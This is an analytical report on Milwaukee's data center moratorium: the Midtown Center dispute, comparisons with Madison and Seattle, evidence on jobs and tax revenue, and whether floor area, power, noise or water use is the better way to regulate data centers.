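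Late in the negotiations, AFS added a computing facility of up to 19,000 square feet. AFS never used the words "data center" in its filing, although the plan included cooling equipment and backup generators, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Ald. Mark Chambers Attempts To Set Record Straight About Midtown ‘Data Center’*. In May the Sherman Park Community Association, a neighborhood group, circulated an image of a huge data center campus covering the whole property, but later removed the image. Chambers replied on 14 May that the plan included "nothing even close" to the campuses people had in mind. He also said that residents had not received nearly enough information, and that the commission would not hear the proposal the following week as planned. The public information meetings that followed numbered three.

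Chambers had a good case that the facility was small. It would have been about 1% as large as the first phase of Microsoft's Mount Pleasant data center. Trent Overhue, a co-owner of AFS, expected it to draw nine to ten megawatts, which is less than 3% of Cloverleaf's 350-megawatt figure for new data centers.

But the facility would have drawn slightly more power than the 8.6 megawatts listed for the entire Data Holdings building, which has more than twice the floor area, so it was not small for a data center inside the city. Lafayette Crump, the commissioner of city development, told the City Plan Commission that the facility would use minimal water or power, according to the Milwaukee City Plan Commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 29 June. This was a fair description of its water use, since the closed-loop cooling would have used less than five gallons a day, but it is hard to defend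 for power. Overhue's figures were also confusing. Jannene reported that AFS planned to expand the building's electrical service from about three megawatts to seven, which is less than the facility's stated draw.

The 29 June meeting lasted about seven hours. The minutes list 39 people who testified against the project and six who testified for it. These numbers don't measure neighborhood opinion, because many of the opponents belonged to the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which had also turned out in large numbers at the information meetings. Other opponents came from the Milwaukee Democratic Socialists of America and from neighborhood groups in Sherman Park and Metcalfe Park. Alderman Peter Burgelis, who later cosponsored the moratorium, is also on the list.

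Opponents worried about noise, flooding, traffic, strain on the power grid and higher electric bills. Some objected that the housing and library depended on approval of the storage and computing. Others said that AFS was targeting a Black, Brown and low-income area for out-of-state profit while creating few local jobs. Overhue estimated about 15 positions, which he hoped to fill locally, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service's *Here’s what residents are saying about proposed redevelopment in Midtown Center* (2026).

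Secrecy was another complaint. Mabel Lamb, executive director of the Sherman Park Community Association, said residents wanted to know who would run the facility. Overhue said his own companies would run it, but nondisclosure agreements prevented him from naming the organization the facility would serve. Crump said it would be unfair to demand a client list from this business when the city did not ask others for one. Data Holdings cannot name most of its own customers, so it also benefits when the city does not ask for client lists.

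City staff recommended approval with 12 conditions. Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service reported that these included limits on power and generator use, a projected sound study, and a second study within 90 days of opening. When Burgelis asked what would happen if the facility failed a sound study, staff said the city could withhold or revoke permits, issue orders or go to court.

Chambers defended the project at the hearing, although Overhue's late addition had frustrated him. He called the storage and computing a necessary compromise to pay for the housing and library, and said it was not his job to decide "based on the loudest voices in the room". Gorman needed to start construction by 31 July to keep its tax credit financing without an extension. The commission could not agree on conditions and voted unanimously to postpone its decision.

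AFS dropped the computing facility on 1 July. In a 6 July statement, *Developer agrees to remove computing facility from Midtown Center project*, Chambers acknowledged that the city would lose potential tax revenue but said the new plan better reflected what residents wanted. But on 20 July, when the commission unanimously approved the rest of the project, he told the commission, "Misinformation spread much faster than facts," according to Urban Milwaukee's *Midtown Walmart Redevelopment Wins Approval After Contentious Fight*. The revised plan expanded the storage area to about 108,000 square feet. Crump said computing would have generated three to five times as much property tax per square foot as storage.

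### Why the draft rules would not have stopped it

The council had draft data center rules before it throughout the dispute, but according to Jannene, they would not have applied to the project because AFS had already submitted its application and the facility was under 20,000 square feet, the limit for the draft's lightest review.

The filing date is the stronger reason, because the old code would normally have governed the application. The facility's size may not have been enough by itself, because reports describe the draft as limiting data centers to industrial land, and the Walmart is in a shopping center. But Jannene reported in June that the draft would permit the facility. The draft may have made an exception for small centers outside industrial districts, or the reports may have been based only on floor area.

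Fonseca told the commission that the 12 conditions for Midtown were stricter than the draft rules. A developer with a similar project on industrial land could therefore have faced fewer demands under the draft rules than AFS faced without them. The moratorium has no minimum size, so it covers such a project for now.

Opponents stopped the Midtown facility without a moratorium or any data center rules. They could do so because Midtown Center has an overlay, a set of extra zoning standards for one area, and AFS needed the commission's permission to depart from it. The commission's decision was final and did not go to a council vote. This is some evidence that the city can handle a data center through ordinary public review. But the review took place only because of the overlay. A developer who chose a building elsewhere might have needed no hearing, and the sponsors' argument is strongest for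 such projects.

### What residents said in September

Several people who had opposed the Midtown facility returned for the City Plan Commission's 28 September hearing on the moratorium. Jannene names Lamb and Stacy Smiter, a real estate agent, among those who spoke in favor of the pause. In June, opponents of the Midtown project had asked for a 24-month moratorium, twice as long as the one-year version.

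Many supporters said the city did not know enough about the effects of data centers. Melody McCurtis, deputy director of the neighborhood organization Metcalfe Park Community Bridges, argued that the city could not approve development without knowing its impact.

A pause gives the city time for research, but someone still has to do it. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings, July 2026) argues that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather data, improve transparency and work with industry and residents. Milwaukee had trouble gathering data in June. Stephanie Bloomingdale, who chairs the City Plan Commission, wanted to know what existing facilities sounded like from outside, and commissioners discussed an independent study of a facility AFS already ran. The nearest AFS facility was in Springfield, Missouri, and Crump said the department had no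 budget for such work. Measuring noise and electricity use at data centers already in Milwaukee, including Data Holdings, would be easier.

McCurtis also argued that if the city allowed data centers to go up immediately on land already zoned for heavy industry, the effects would fall disproportionately on Black and Brown residents because of where that land is. Jannene's account includes no map or population figures to test this claim, but comparing a map of heavy industrial land with census data for the surrounding blocks would test it.

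If McCurtis is right, her argument is also a serious objection to the July draft of the permanent rules, which would send data centers to that same land and let the smallest open without a legislative hearing. Dimitrijevic narrowed the draft partly to avoid giving some districts too many data centers, but the change could concentrate them in the neighborhoods McCurtis wants to protect. The pause only delays that result, so McCurtis's side would gain nothing lasting unless the city changed the location rule or required stronger protections on those sites.

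### What supporters want and what a zoning pause can do

The moratorium's supporters disagree about AI. Dimitrijevic told Jannene in July that AI "actually has some benefits, but we've got to regulate it", and she told CBS 58 that the sponsors were "not trying to stop innovation". The op-ed with Stamper says Milwaukee should be in a position to benefit from AI.

According to Jannene, Alderman Alex Brower, another sponsor, thanked the Party for Socialism and Liberation and the Democratic Socialists on the day of the vote. He called the vote a message to "tech barons" and said a "revolt against AI" was under way.

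An online petition, *Ban Large Data Centers and Regulate Smaller Ones in Milwaukee*, had argued for rules instead of a pause and urged the council to pass the permanent ordinance. Chambers cosponsored that ordinance while defending the Midtown facility. He must also have voted for the moratorium, since the vote was unanimous and he was not one of the two members who missed it.

A one-year zoning pause suits Dimitrijevic's aim best. It holds off most applications while planners write rules, and it ends when the rules pass. It also serves a more modest goal that the petition attributes to Brower, economic development "driven by public input", because the only process still open to developers includes public hearings.

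The pause can do much less to advance a revolt against AI. Existing data centers can keep running, people in Milwaukee can keep using AI systems hosted elsewhere, and a company that the city turns away can look for a site in another town. Brower called the vote a message, and it may have some value as one, but the pause ends in a year, or sooner if the council writes rules under which data centers can open.

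The council wants data centers to be compatible with the city's Climate and Equity Plan, according to the ordinance, and Dimitrijevic and Stamper argue that every unit of government should do what it can to slow data center development. Milwaukee's pause can keep a ten-megawatt project out of the city for a year, but it doesn't affect the campuses in Mount Pleasant and Port Washington, which account for far more of the energy demand.

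Zoning is also an indirect way to control energy use. The city of Madison does not regulate energy or water use, according to In Business Madison's *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*. Milwaukee's draft comes closer to regulating energy use by requiring energy reports for medium-sized centers, but this requirement would not cap how much energy they use.

Electric bills are mostly outside the city's control because the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, a state agency, decides what utilities may charge. Dimitrijevic submitted written testimony to the commission opposing a We Energies proposal for special rates for very large customers such as data centers, and then sponsored a council file on the subject. The concern, according to a press release published by Urban Milwaukee, was that ordinary customers could pay part of the cost of serving data centers. The zoning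 pause does not affect the state's decision on that question.

Madison's moratorium is a better example of what a city can accomplish in a year. The city has proposed restrictions on data centers' size, location and noise. A developer of any data center over 10,000 square feet would have to submit a plan for meeting the noise limits before starting construction, and a separate measure would raise the fines for breaking them. Madison would also restrict data centers of up to 10,000 square feet to business and commercial districts, whereas Milwaukee's July draft would put them on heavy industrial land. Madison's approach would partly answer McCurtis's objection, but in Milwaukee it could bring small data centers back to shopping centers like Midtown.

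## The case for review without a pause

Milwaukee's business groups also asked for data center rules, but they saw no need to stop taking applications while the city wrote them. Andrew Davis of the Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce urged the council to reject the moratorium and "act promptly through its existing public-review process" to set standards, Jannene reported. Davis argued that clear, enforceable standards could address residents' concerns without the city losing jobs, growth or regional competitiveness.

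Chris Mambu Rasch of Building Advantage, the construction group, proposed judging each project as a special use. The city could then examine a project's demands on the power grid, its noise and its fit with the neighborhood "without shutting the door on high-value, responsible development".

Joel Roberts, the technology entrepreneur who spoke against the pause at the City Plan Commission in September, said data centers would bring the city tax revenue. But his example, the Potawatomi data center, pays no property tax.

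The online petition *Ban Large Data Centers and Regulate Smaller Ones in Milwaukee* has the best slogan for review without a pause: "Milwaukee doesn't need a freeze — it needs a framework." But it also calls for a ban on data centers larger than 60,000 square feet, which the business groups would be unlikely to welcome. The petition describes an early draft that still allowed data centers on light industrial land, so it probably dates from before July, when Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic decided to seek a pause. Some signers may have supported the pause once the rules fell behind schedule.

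### How special use review would work

A developer who wants a special use applies to the Board of Zoning Appeals, which reviews the project in public and can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. Milwaukee's draft rules use this process only for medium-sized data centers, and Building Advantage's proposal would in effect extend it to the whole industry. The conditions that city staff wrote for the Midtown Center project suggest what the board could require.

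But a board can review only the uses that the zoning code lists as special, and Milwaukee's code did not mention data centers. If the council had rejected the moratorium and done nothing else, many projects would have needed no hearing. This is a good argument, and it is the sponsors' main reply to the letters.

But the council could have closed that gap with a short amendment. The amendment could have used the moratorium's definition of a data center and made every data center a special use until the permanent rules were ready. It would have needed the same notices, hearing and votes as the moratorium, which took less than three months from Dimitrijevic's announcement to the final vote. Jannene's reports do not mention anyone on the council proposing this.

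Under such an amendment, the board would have judged the first applications without noise or energy limits written for data centers. The council now has the same problem with any developer who asks for a planned development. But the council has wide freedom to refuse, because rezoning is a legislative decision, while a zoning board has to apply the criteria in the code. Residents might therefore prefer the council, since a developer would probably find the board easier to satisfy.

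Davis asked for prompt standards, but Dimitrijevic had already tried to write them without a pause. "The regulation was even a lot harder than I imagined," she told Jannene in July. Her revisions to the draft then delayed its hearing from July to the fall. A simpler ordinance might have passed sooner, but it would have left out some of the protections Davis said the standards should provide.

### How many jobs data centers bring

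Jannene reported that the business groups argued a moratorium could reduce investment, job creation and tax revenue, and that Council President José G. Pérez had urged planners to consider the fiscal benefits of data centers alongside their costs. These benefits vary greatly in size, and permanent employment is the smallest.

Guo and Seshadri (2026), in *Winning the AI Race*, cite a projection that data centers will directly employ 1,143 people in Wisconsin in 2029, or about four of every 10,000 jobs in the state, up from 360 people in 2024. The two University of Wisconsin–Madison economists favor data center investment but write that data centers "are not a mass-employment strategy". In Illinois, companies in the state's incentive program have committed about $10.7 billion and only 731 full-time jobs, or about one job for every $15 million. Data Holdings created more jobs per dollar, with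 ten employees in a $33 million building when it opened, but ten jobs make little difference to a city of Milwaukee's size.

Construction employs more people for a shorter time. Microsoft had more than 3,000 workers at Mount Pleasant at the peak of the first phase. Guo and Seshadri calculate that construction employment in Racine County, which includes Mount Pleasant, rose 17.4% in two years, compared with 7.1% statewide. Total employment in the county fell slightly over the same period. A project the size of the Midtown computing facility would need a much smaller crew, and many of its workers could come from other local jobs.

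Opponents of a moratorium in Seattle have cited much larger numbers. The Seattle Times opinion essay *Seattle's data center moratorium* cites Brookings research on 93 counties where a first large data center opened between 2008 and 2024. According to the essay, private employment rose 4% to 5% over five to six years, construction employment 11% and information-sector employment 22%, and real wages rose 3% to 4%.

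These figures come from *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, by the economists Bahar and Wright (2026). In the version dated 5 May, they used a method called synthetic control. For each of the 93 counties, they combined data from counties without a large data center into a comparison whose employment had followed the same path before the data center arrived. They treated the gap that opened afterward as the data center's effect. Developers tend to choose places that are already growing, so in a simple comparison, growth that was coming anyway would look like the data center's effect.

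For the median county, the estimate was about 4,400 additional private-sector jobs after six years. Yet Bahar and Wright put the operations staff of a typical hyperscale campus at only 50 to 200, so nearly all the estimated gain would have to come from construction, suppliers and other businesses. About half the counties later attracted more data centers, and the estimate includes their effect. Information-sector employment rose 43% in counties with only hyperscale centers, but counties with only colocation centers had no measurable gain in that sector. Construction employment rose by similar amounts in both.

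In a summary of the research for the magazine Site Selection, published under the same title, Bahar and Wright called the 22% figure "the least settled of our findings", because data centers may have gone to counties where the information sector was about to grow.

Brookings has since revised the results that the Seattle essay cited. *New evidence on data center employment effects* describes the new version, which covers about 1,500 data centers and 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled. Bahar and Wright now compare places that got a data center with places that nearly did, a fairer test because both had attracted developers. Data processing employment rose 56% over the first decade, but from a small base, and a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change. The summary no longer gives a figure for total private employment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft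 all donate to Brookings, although the revision made the findings less favorable to the industry.

Other researchers find wider gains. In Georgia Tech's *The economic impact of data centers*, Yue and Zeng estimate that a new data center raises employment in its county by about 3.5% and wages by 5%, with metropolitan areas getting most of the benefit. The working paper *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* also reports positive effects on employment and wages. Researchers therefore still disagree about how large data centers affect local economies, but a metropolitan county like Milwaukee's may be more likely than most to benefit.

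But the figures in the Seattle essay cannot support a claim about small data centers in a city. In their May study, Bahar and Wright counted a data center as large only if it had more than 100,000 square feet, which is more than twice the size of the Data Holdings building and five times the size of the Midtown facility. They also left out established data center markets, including the Chicago area. Direct counts are more useful for small buildings. Data Holdings has a staff of eight, and Midtown is expected to have about 15 positions.

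### How much tax they pay

Property tax is a stronger argument than employment, at least for the largest campuses. Microsoft's campus could eventually bring Mount Pleasant over $76 million a year, according to Guo and Seshadri, although the village must first use much of that money to repay the debt that financed the site. The Seattle essay uses the example of Quincy, a small town in central Washington. Data centers are seven of the ten largest taxpayers in the surrounding county, and those ten paid $54 million in 2025. Quincy has used its larger tax base to build a high school, a hospital and a fire station. But Microsoft's campus there has more than 20 buildings and over two million square feet, and Milwaukee has no room for anything similar.

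A small data center would bring in much less. Guo and Seshadri assume $3.5 million in annual property tax for every $1 billion invested. At that rate, a $33 million building on taxable land would pay about $116,000 a year. The true figure could be higher, because most of the investment in a large campus goes to equipment rather than the building. It would still be a small sum for the city budget.

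The gain also depends on what else could use the land. Madison's mayor, Satya Rhodes-Conway, told Isthmus that data centers pay property tax, but that demand for land in Madison made it "hard to imagine" that one would be the best use. At Midtown Center the alternative was self-storage, which the city expected to pay much less tax per square foot than computing. A data center may therefore be good for the tax base if it fills the back of an empty store, but may not be if it takes a site that could hold apartments or a factory.

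The largest projects are a more complicated case because Wisconsin exempts data centers from sales tax on computers, cooling systems, generators and electricity. Wisconsin Watch (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, reported an estimate by the state's Legislative Fiscal Bureau that Wisconsin will forgo $1.5 billion while companies build four certified projects, in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington, Beaver Dam and Verona, and $369 million a year after that.

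Economists disagree about how much of this is a real loss. Ross Milton, a tax expert at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Wisconsin Watch that the state could probably never have collected the money, because the companies would likely have built elsewhere without the exemption. Guo and Seshadri doubt that the exemption decides where companies build, because nearly every competing state offers one and they consider access to power the tighter constraint. If they are right, Wisconsin is giving up revenue on projects that it might have attracted anyway.

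Small data centers in Milwaukee mostly fall outside this dispute. WEDC's *Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption (DCSTE)* (2026), the program guidelines of the state's economic development agency, requires a company in a county of more than 100,000 people to invest at least $150 million over five years to qualify. The agency's earlier flyer, WEDC's *Data Center Sales and Use Tax Exemption* (2024), also stated that "co-location models are not eligible". The 2026 guidelines omit that sentence and count tenants' spending toward the minimum, so a very large colocation center might now qualify. A building like the one Data Holdings opened in 2013 would fall far short of $150 million, so its owner would pay the ordinary sales tax. This helps the opponents' argument because a small center brings in modest revenue without the state giving up any tax to get it.

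A pause costs the city this revenue only if a developer who would have built there goes elsewhere for good. Guo and Seshadri modeled a two-year moratorium across Wisconsin, assuming that half of the pending investment would leave permanently. They estimated a loss of up to $17 million a year in local property tax, most of it from one proposed $8 billion project in Janesville. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and Milwaukee has no pending project like the one in Janesville.

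Their objection to a statewide pause is also partly an argument for letting Milwaukee decide. They want communities to keep their ordinary power over land use, and they point out that DeForest, a village near Madison, stopped a $12 billion campus by refusing to annex the land. But they also complain that a blanket pause treats projects that meet good standards the same as projects that don't. That criticism applies to Milwaukee's moratorium, which has no minimum project size.

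### What Madison did with its year

Madison approved its moratorium on data centers larger than 10,000 square feet on 13 January 2026, nine months before Milwaukee acted. Madison's moratorium is therefore the best local test of whether a pause leads to rules. It expires on 24 January 2027.

When Rhodes-Conway proposed the pause, she told Isthmus that the city had "barely started" its research. City staff held a public information meeting in June and presented a draft framework in the fall. The City of Madison reports that staff then tightened the draft in response to public comments, cutting the maximum size of a data center from 100,000 square feet to 75,000. For centers of 50,000 to 75,000 square feet, they increased the required distance to residential areas from 300 feet to 500.

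The resulting ordinance would ban hyperscale data centers. To prevent data center campuses, it would also require centers over 10,000 square feet to be at least 1,000 feet apart. Centers between 10,000 and 50,000 square feet could go only in certain employment and campus districts, and larger ones only on industrial land. The 75,000-square-foot cap would allow a building the size of Data Holdings' current one, but not one twice as large.

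Madison has not adopted any of this yet. The council received the ordinance on 24 November, and the Plan Commission heard public comment six days later. The commission will vote on its recommendation on 11 January, which leaves the council 13 days to act before the moratorium expires. The council could approve a short extension. The city warns that if the pause ends without new rules, developers could build almost any type of data center in its business areas with very few controls.

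The pause has produced a detailed ordinance, though the ordinance took more than ten months to reach the council. It is less clear that the work required a pause, since staff could have done the same research while the city kept taking applications. No one has applied to build a data center in Madison, so the moratorium has not blocked a project or protected the city from one. But nobody knew in January that no applications would come, and developers had already shown interest in nearby DeForest.

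Milwaukee's experience supports the opponents on this point. Its council had a draft with size tiers and location limits in May, five months before the pause began. Milwaukee did not need a moratorium to write rules, but neither it nor Madison has adopted them quickly. A pause may help by setting a deadline. Madison's staff and commissions are working toward 24 January, while Milwaukee's draft had no fixed date and was delayed from one meeting to the next.

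### Seattle's narrower pause

Seattle had actual proposals to deal with. In April 2026, reports emerged that four companies had approached the city's electric utility about five large data centers with a combined maximum demand of 369 megawatts. The Seattle City Council unanimously approved a one-year emergency moratorium on 9 June, according to its announcement, *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*.

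Seattle's pause applies only to data centers with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes, a unit close to the megawatt. That is enough power for about 16,000 homes, according to the Seattle Times essay. The Data Holdings building and the Midtown facility would each use about half that or less, so Seattle would have let both go ahead under its ordinary rules. Councilmember Eddie Lin, a sponsor, said the city's smaller colocation centers process data for 911 call centers, hospitals and universities. He said the city could support them while it wrote safeguards for very large AI data centers.

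The council also directed city departments to study the effects on the power grid, water, utility rates, land use, jobs and public health. The Seattle essay called the council's concerns legitimate but argued that each had a more precise remedy, such as rates that make data centers pay the full cost of their service, water standards or noise limits. It added that the studies could go ahead "without halting a single application".

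That is true of the studies, but a company that applies while they are under way could win approval before the city acts on the results. Seattle had reason to worry about this because it had five large proposals to consider. Seattle also has more alternatives than Milwaukee, because it owns its electric utility and can charge data centers more for power. The state sets those rates in Milwaukee, so the city has to rely more on zoning.

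Seattle's emergency ordinance let the council vote first and hold its public hearing within 60 days. Milwaukee had to hold its hearing before the vote, so developers had more than eleven weeks' notice between Dimitrijevic's July announcement and the start of the pause. Jannene has not reported that any developer filed an application in that time. This suggests that few companies were waiting to build in Milwaukee, which weakens both the sponsors' claim that the city urgently needed a pause and the business groups' claim that a pause would drive away investment.

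## Whether small data centers should be treated like very large ones

Milwaukee's moratorium applies to data centers of any size. Ryan Brooks of Data Holdings and Alderman Robert Bauman argue that data centers differ in kind. Brooks testified for the pause and Bauman sponsored it, so their argument matters most for the permanent rules.

At the zoning committee's meeting on 6 October, Bauman said that "there are data centers and then there are data centers" and complained of "roping all data centers into one bucket," Jannene reported. Bauman's example was Data Holdings, which has close neighbors and, Bauman said, no history of complaints. Bauman also said that some data centers certainly have a negative impact.

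Tanya Fonseca, the city's planning manager, told the committee that planners were examining noise and air quality as ways to tell data centers apart. This approach is consistent with Bauman's premise, but it would classify buildings by their effects on neighbors instead of by size. A small building with loud fans could then face stricter rules than a larger, quieter one.

The dropped amendment listed under Bauman's name would have restricted data centers according to who owned them. It would have let the Potawatomi build a very large data center on tribal land while barring another company from opening a very small one. Bauman's October argument is better than the amendment because neighbors have reason to care about noise and exhaust no matter who owns the building.

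Smaller projects have also drawn opposition, though Bauman attributed it to AI facilities on large rural sites. Thirty-nine people testified against the Midtown Center facility, which was small and urban. *Johnson Creek Weighs Smaller Data Center In Era Of Big Backlash* (Schulz, 2026) describes a similar dispute in a village between Milwaukee and Madison, where residents complained of short notice, unanswered questions and possible harm to wildlife. The village administrator says local rules already prevent a hyperscale center, so these residents were objecting to a smaller one.

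Milwaukee would also have trouble writing separate rules for AI. The City of Madison says its zoning code cannot treat data centers that support AI models differently from those that run private servers or cloud storage.

The city had a practical reason to include small projects in the pause. Dane County, which surrounds Madison, chose an 18-month moratorium that would cover only hyperscale centers, according to In Business Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium*. Fonseca does not expect a hyperscale center in Milwaukee, so a pause like Dane County's would probably have stopped no projects there. Milwaukee needs a way to sort the small and medium-sized data centers that could fit in the city.

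### Five data centers compared

Data Center Map's *Data Holdings Milwaukee* gives the power capacity of the Potawatomi building. *Data Centers in 2026*, a talk by University of Wisconsin–Madison data scientist Haensch (2026), gives the power figures for the two hyperscale campuses.

| Facility | Status | Size | Power | Cooling water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Holdings, Milwaukee | Open since 2013 | 46,000 square feet | 8.6 MW when fully equipped | None, according to the company |
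| Midtown Center, Milwaukee | Developer dropped it in July 2026 | Up to 19,000 square feet | 9 to 10 MW | Closed loop, under 5 gallons a day |
| RadiusDC, Johnson Creek | Village board takes it up again on 11 January | 100,000 square feet | 20 MW | Closed loop, 30,000 gallons to fill |
| Vantage, Port Washington | Under construction, opening around 2028 | Four data centers on 672 acres | 902 MW | Closed loop |
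| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant | First center open, more to come | Over 5.8 million square feet in the October 2026 plan | 2,000 MW | 8.4 million gallons a year |

The Microsoft figures may not all cover the same buildings. Casey (2026), in *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant*, reported that the October plan has seven data centers, plus offices and guardhouses, as part of an expansion, while Haensch's figure of 2,000 megawatts is for the campus.

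Even so, Data Holdings at full capacity would use less than half of one percent as much power as the Microsoft campus. At about 800 homes per megawatt, the campus would use as much electricity as 1.6 million homes, about seven times the number of households in Milwaukee. If the concern is the regional power grid, Bauman is right that the two don't belong in one category.

Water use depends more on the cooling system. Microsoft's 8.4 million gallons a year averages 23,000 a day. The Johnson Creek center's developer says it would need 30,000 gallons once, plus occasional top-offs. But Data Holdings says its own cooling saves 3.2 million gallons a year. If that is right, a building of the same size with ordinary evaporative cooling could use more than a third as much water as the whole Microsoft campus.

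Baxtel's *Data Holdings Milwaukee*, another industry directory entry, lists two redundant diesel generators at the Potawatomi building. The largest diesel generators that data centers commonly install produce 3 to 4 megawatts each, so two could not back up the building's listed capacity of 8.6 megawatts. Baxtel also lists about 15,000 square feet of data center space, while Data Center Map lists 25,000 for the fully equipped building. Both details suggest that the building now draws well under 8.6 megawatts, unless Baxtel's entry is out of date.

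A large campus needs far more backup power than a small data center. If Microsoft backed up all 2,000 megawatts with 3-megawatt diesel generators, it would need nearly 700, though an operator can leave some AI computing without backup.

Small data centers in cities can, however, be closer to homes than very large ones, because large sites have room for a buffer that a city lot lacks. Data Holdings is 20 feet from its nearest neighbors because it is in a city. The developer of the Midtown facility planned to put it as far as possible from the houses near N. 60th Street. The Johnson Creek site covers nearly 40 acres, and Microsoft's first Mount Pleasant center covers 315, according to Lehr (2026), in *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*.

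### Why floor area is an imperfect measure

Floor area is easy to check, and it limits how much equipment fits. Madison's staff believe their proposed limits on size and location would restrict mechanical equipment enough that a new data center would be no noisier than existing facilities of similar size.

But power per square foot varies widely among data centers. The Midtown facility would have drawn about 500 watts per square foot, compared with about 190 at a fully equipped Data Holdings and 200 at Johnson Creek. In Franklin, a suburb south of Milwaukee, a 27,000-square-foot data center has 3.0 megawatts of generator capacity, according to BizTimes' *Expedient data center in Franklin sold for $8.1 million* (2026). That is about 110 watts per square foot.

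Milwaukee's July draft would therefore regulate some data centers more strictly than others that use more power. A center like Franklin's would need special use approval and an engineer's report on energy use because it has more than 20,000 square feet. One like Midtown's would need neither on heavy industrial land, although it would draw about three times as much power.

The same room can also change a great deal without growing. An example is the 7,500-square-foot suite that Data Holdings finished in 2019, which BizTimes reported could hold 250 cabinets at 2 to 25 kilowatts each:

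- At 2 kilowatts each, 250 cabinets draw 500 kilowatts, or 0.5 megawatts. That is 67 watts per square foot and as much electricity as about 400 homes use.
- At 25 kilowatts each, they draw 6,250 kilowatts, or 6.25 megawatts. That is 833 watts per square foot and as much as about 5,000 homes use.

Demand rises more than twelvefold while the floor area stays at 7,500 square feet. A rule based on floor area would treat the two cases the same.

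AI equipment moves a room's power use toward the upper figure. Haensch says a typical central processing unit, the main chip in an ordinary server, uses 125 to 190 watts. An Nvidia Blackwell AI chip uses 700 to 1,200 watts. Replacing the first with the second multiplies power use by roughly four to ten, not counting memory, networking and cooling.

Air can't easily carry that much heat out of a crowded cabinet. Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air for each degree it warms, so operators of very dense cabinets pipe liquid to metal plates on the chips. Liquid cooling makes cabinets of 50 to 70 kilowatts practical, the range the University of Wisconsin–Madison expects for some of its research computers within a decade. If all 250 cabinets in the 2019 suite reached that level, they would draw 12.5 to 17.5 megawatts, nearly as much as the entire Johnson Creek center.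 Data Holdings doesn't have the power supply or cooling to do this now, but it would not need more floor space.

Liquid cooling does not have to raise water use, because the liquid can circulate in a closed loop. The heat still has to leave the building, usually through outdoor equipment with fans, so more computing tends to mean more or faster fans. But chips can often be cooled with fairly warm liquid, which reduces the need for noisy refrigeration compressors, so the effect on neighbors depends on the design.

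These changes can happen long after the city approves a building. Haensch puts the design life of computing equipment at three to five years and that of the building and its infrastructure at 15 to 25 years, so an operator may replace the computers several times during the building's life. Kirchen reported that Data Holdings would likely work to increase its building's power supply.

### What a city could measure instead

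Megawatts are the best single measure of a data center's demand on the grid. They also indicate how much heat the cooling system must remove and how much backup power the operator may need. But they don't measure how far the data center is from the nearest bedroom or how good its sound barriers are.

A rule based on megawatts has to specify which megawatts it counts. The computers' maximum draw leaves out cooling, while the size of the utility connection may include spare capacity. In the Midtown plans, for example, the reported electrical service of seven megawatts was smaller than the stated draw. A city could ask for the total peak demand that the operator has requested from the utility, then compare it with metered use each year. Rush County, Indiana (2026), requires letters from utilities confirming that they have enough capacity and are willing to serve the project.

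Wisconsin law may limit Milwaukee's ability to regulate data centers by their power demand. Madison's staff say that no municipality in the state can regulate energy or water use. Milwaukee might still be able to use expected demand to decide which projects need a hearing, since that wouldn't cap consumption, but the city attorney would have to settle the question. The Wisconsin village of Ashwaubenon already refers to power in its zoning. Its *Ordinance O6-1-26*, which creates a moratorium on hyperscale centers, describes small and medium-sized centers as commonly needing less than 20 megawatts. The City of Minneapolis' *Data centers* page describes a milder approach, in which operators would have to report their planned energy and water use.

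Generator capacity is easier to inspect, because each machine has its rated output on a plate. It is a useful guide to possible exhaust but can mislead as a measure of size, since an operator that installs twice as many generators as it needs doubles its capacity without adding a computer. The rating also doesn't show how often the generators run or how clean they are. In *I asked a data-center engineer the hard questions*, the City of Linn Valley, Kansas, then drafting rules, reported an engineer's advice to require Tier 4 emissions controls, which greatly reduce diesel exhaust. Operators can also keep test logs. Rush County limits testing to weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. and requires 48 hours' notice to adjacent owners.

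Noise at the property line comes closest to what neighbors experience. Rush County limits it to 60 dBA by day and 45 dBA at night. The dBA scale measures decibels adjusted for human hearing, and an increase of ten sounds about twice as loud. According to the City of Linn Valley's *Noise & Infrasound*, cooling equipment may run continuously, so it has to meet the night limit too.

A small data center can be as loud to its neighbors as a large one. In open air, sound from a compact machine falls by about 20 decibels when the listener moves ten times as far away, and running 100 identical machines instead of one adds about 20 decibels. One cooling unit 20 feet from a house is therefore roughly as loud there as 100 such units 200 feet away, if walls and terrain don't interfere. By this reasoning, size is a poor guide to noise in a dense neighborhood, so Fonseca's interest in noise as a dividing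 line makes sense.

The City of Linn Valley's *Will these facilities be noisy?* describes a draft rule that would keep data centers at least 500 feet from any home, and large ones at least 1,000 feet away. This fixed buffer would exclude the Data Holdings site, while a sound limit would let a quiet building stay close to houses.

Sound limits are harder to enforce well. *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024) describes data centers that draw in cool outside air. They made little noise above 70 degrees Fahrenheit, but residents said the noise grew as the temperature fell and peaked at about 50. An inspector who visited on a summer afternoon would have missed the problem. The Linn Valley engineer's answer was an independent acoustical study with readings at the property line, some of them taken while the generators were running.

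According to Milwaukee City Plan Commission minutes, Commissioner Willie Smith proposed something similar for Midtown. Smith's motion would have made the developer pay for a city-run study of its comparable facilities, done by a firm whose identity the developer would not know. The city would have withheld permits until the study was finished. No other commissioner seconded the motion. Having the developer pay would have answered the complaint that the city had no money for such work, and keeping the firm's identity secret would have made it harder for the operator to prepare for the visit.

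Water use is the easiest to check after a center opens, because the building has a meter. Before then, the cooling design matters most. The Kansas Department of Commerce (2026), whose job is to attract business, correctly notes that a facility cooled only by air needs no water for cooling. Water use would not distinguish the small centers in the table from Johnson Creek's, because all of them recirculate their coolant.

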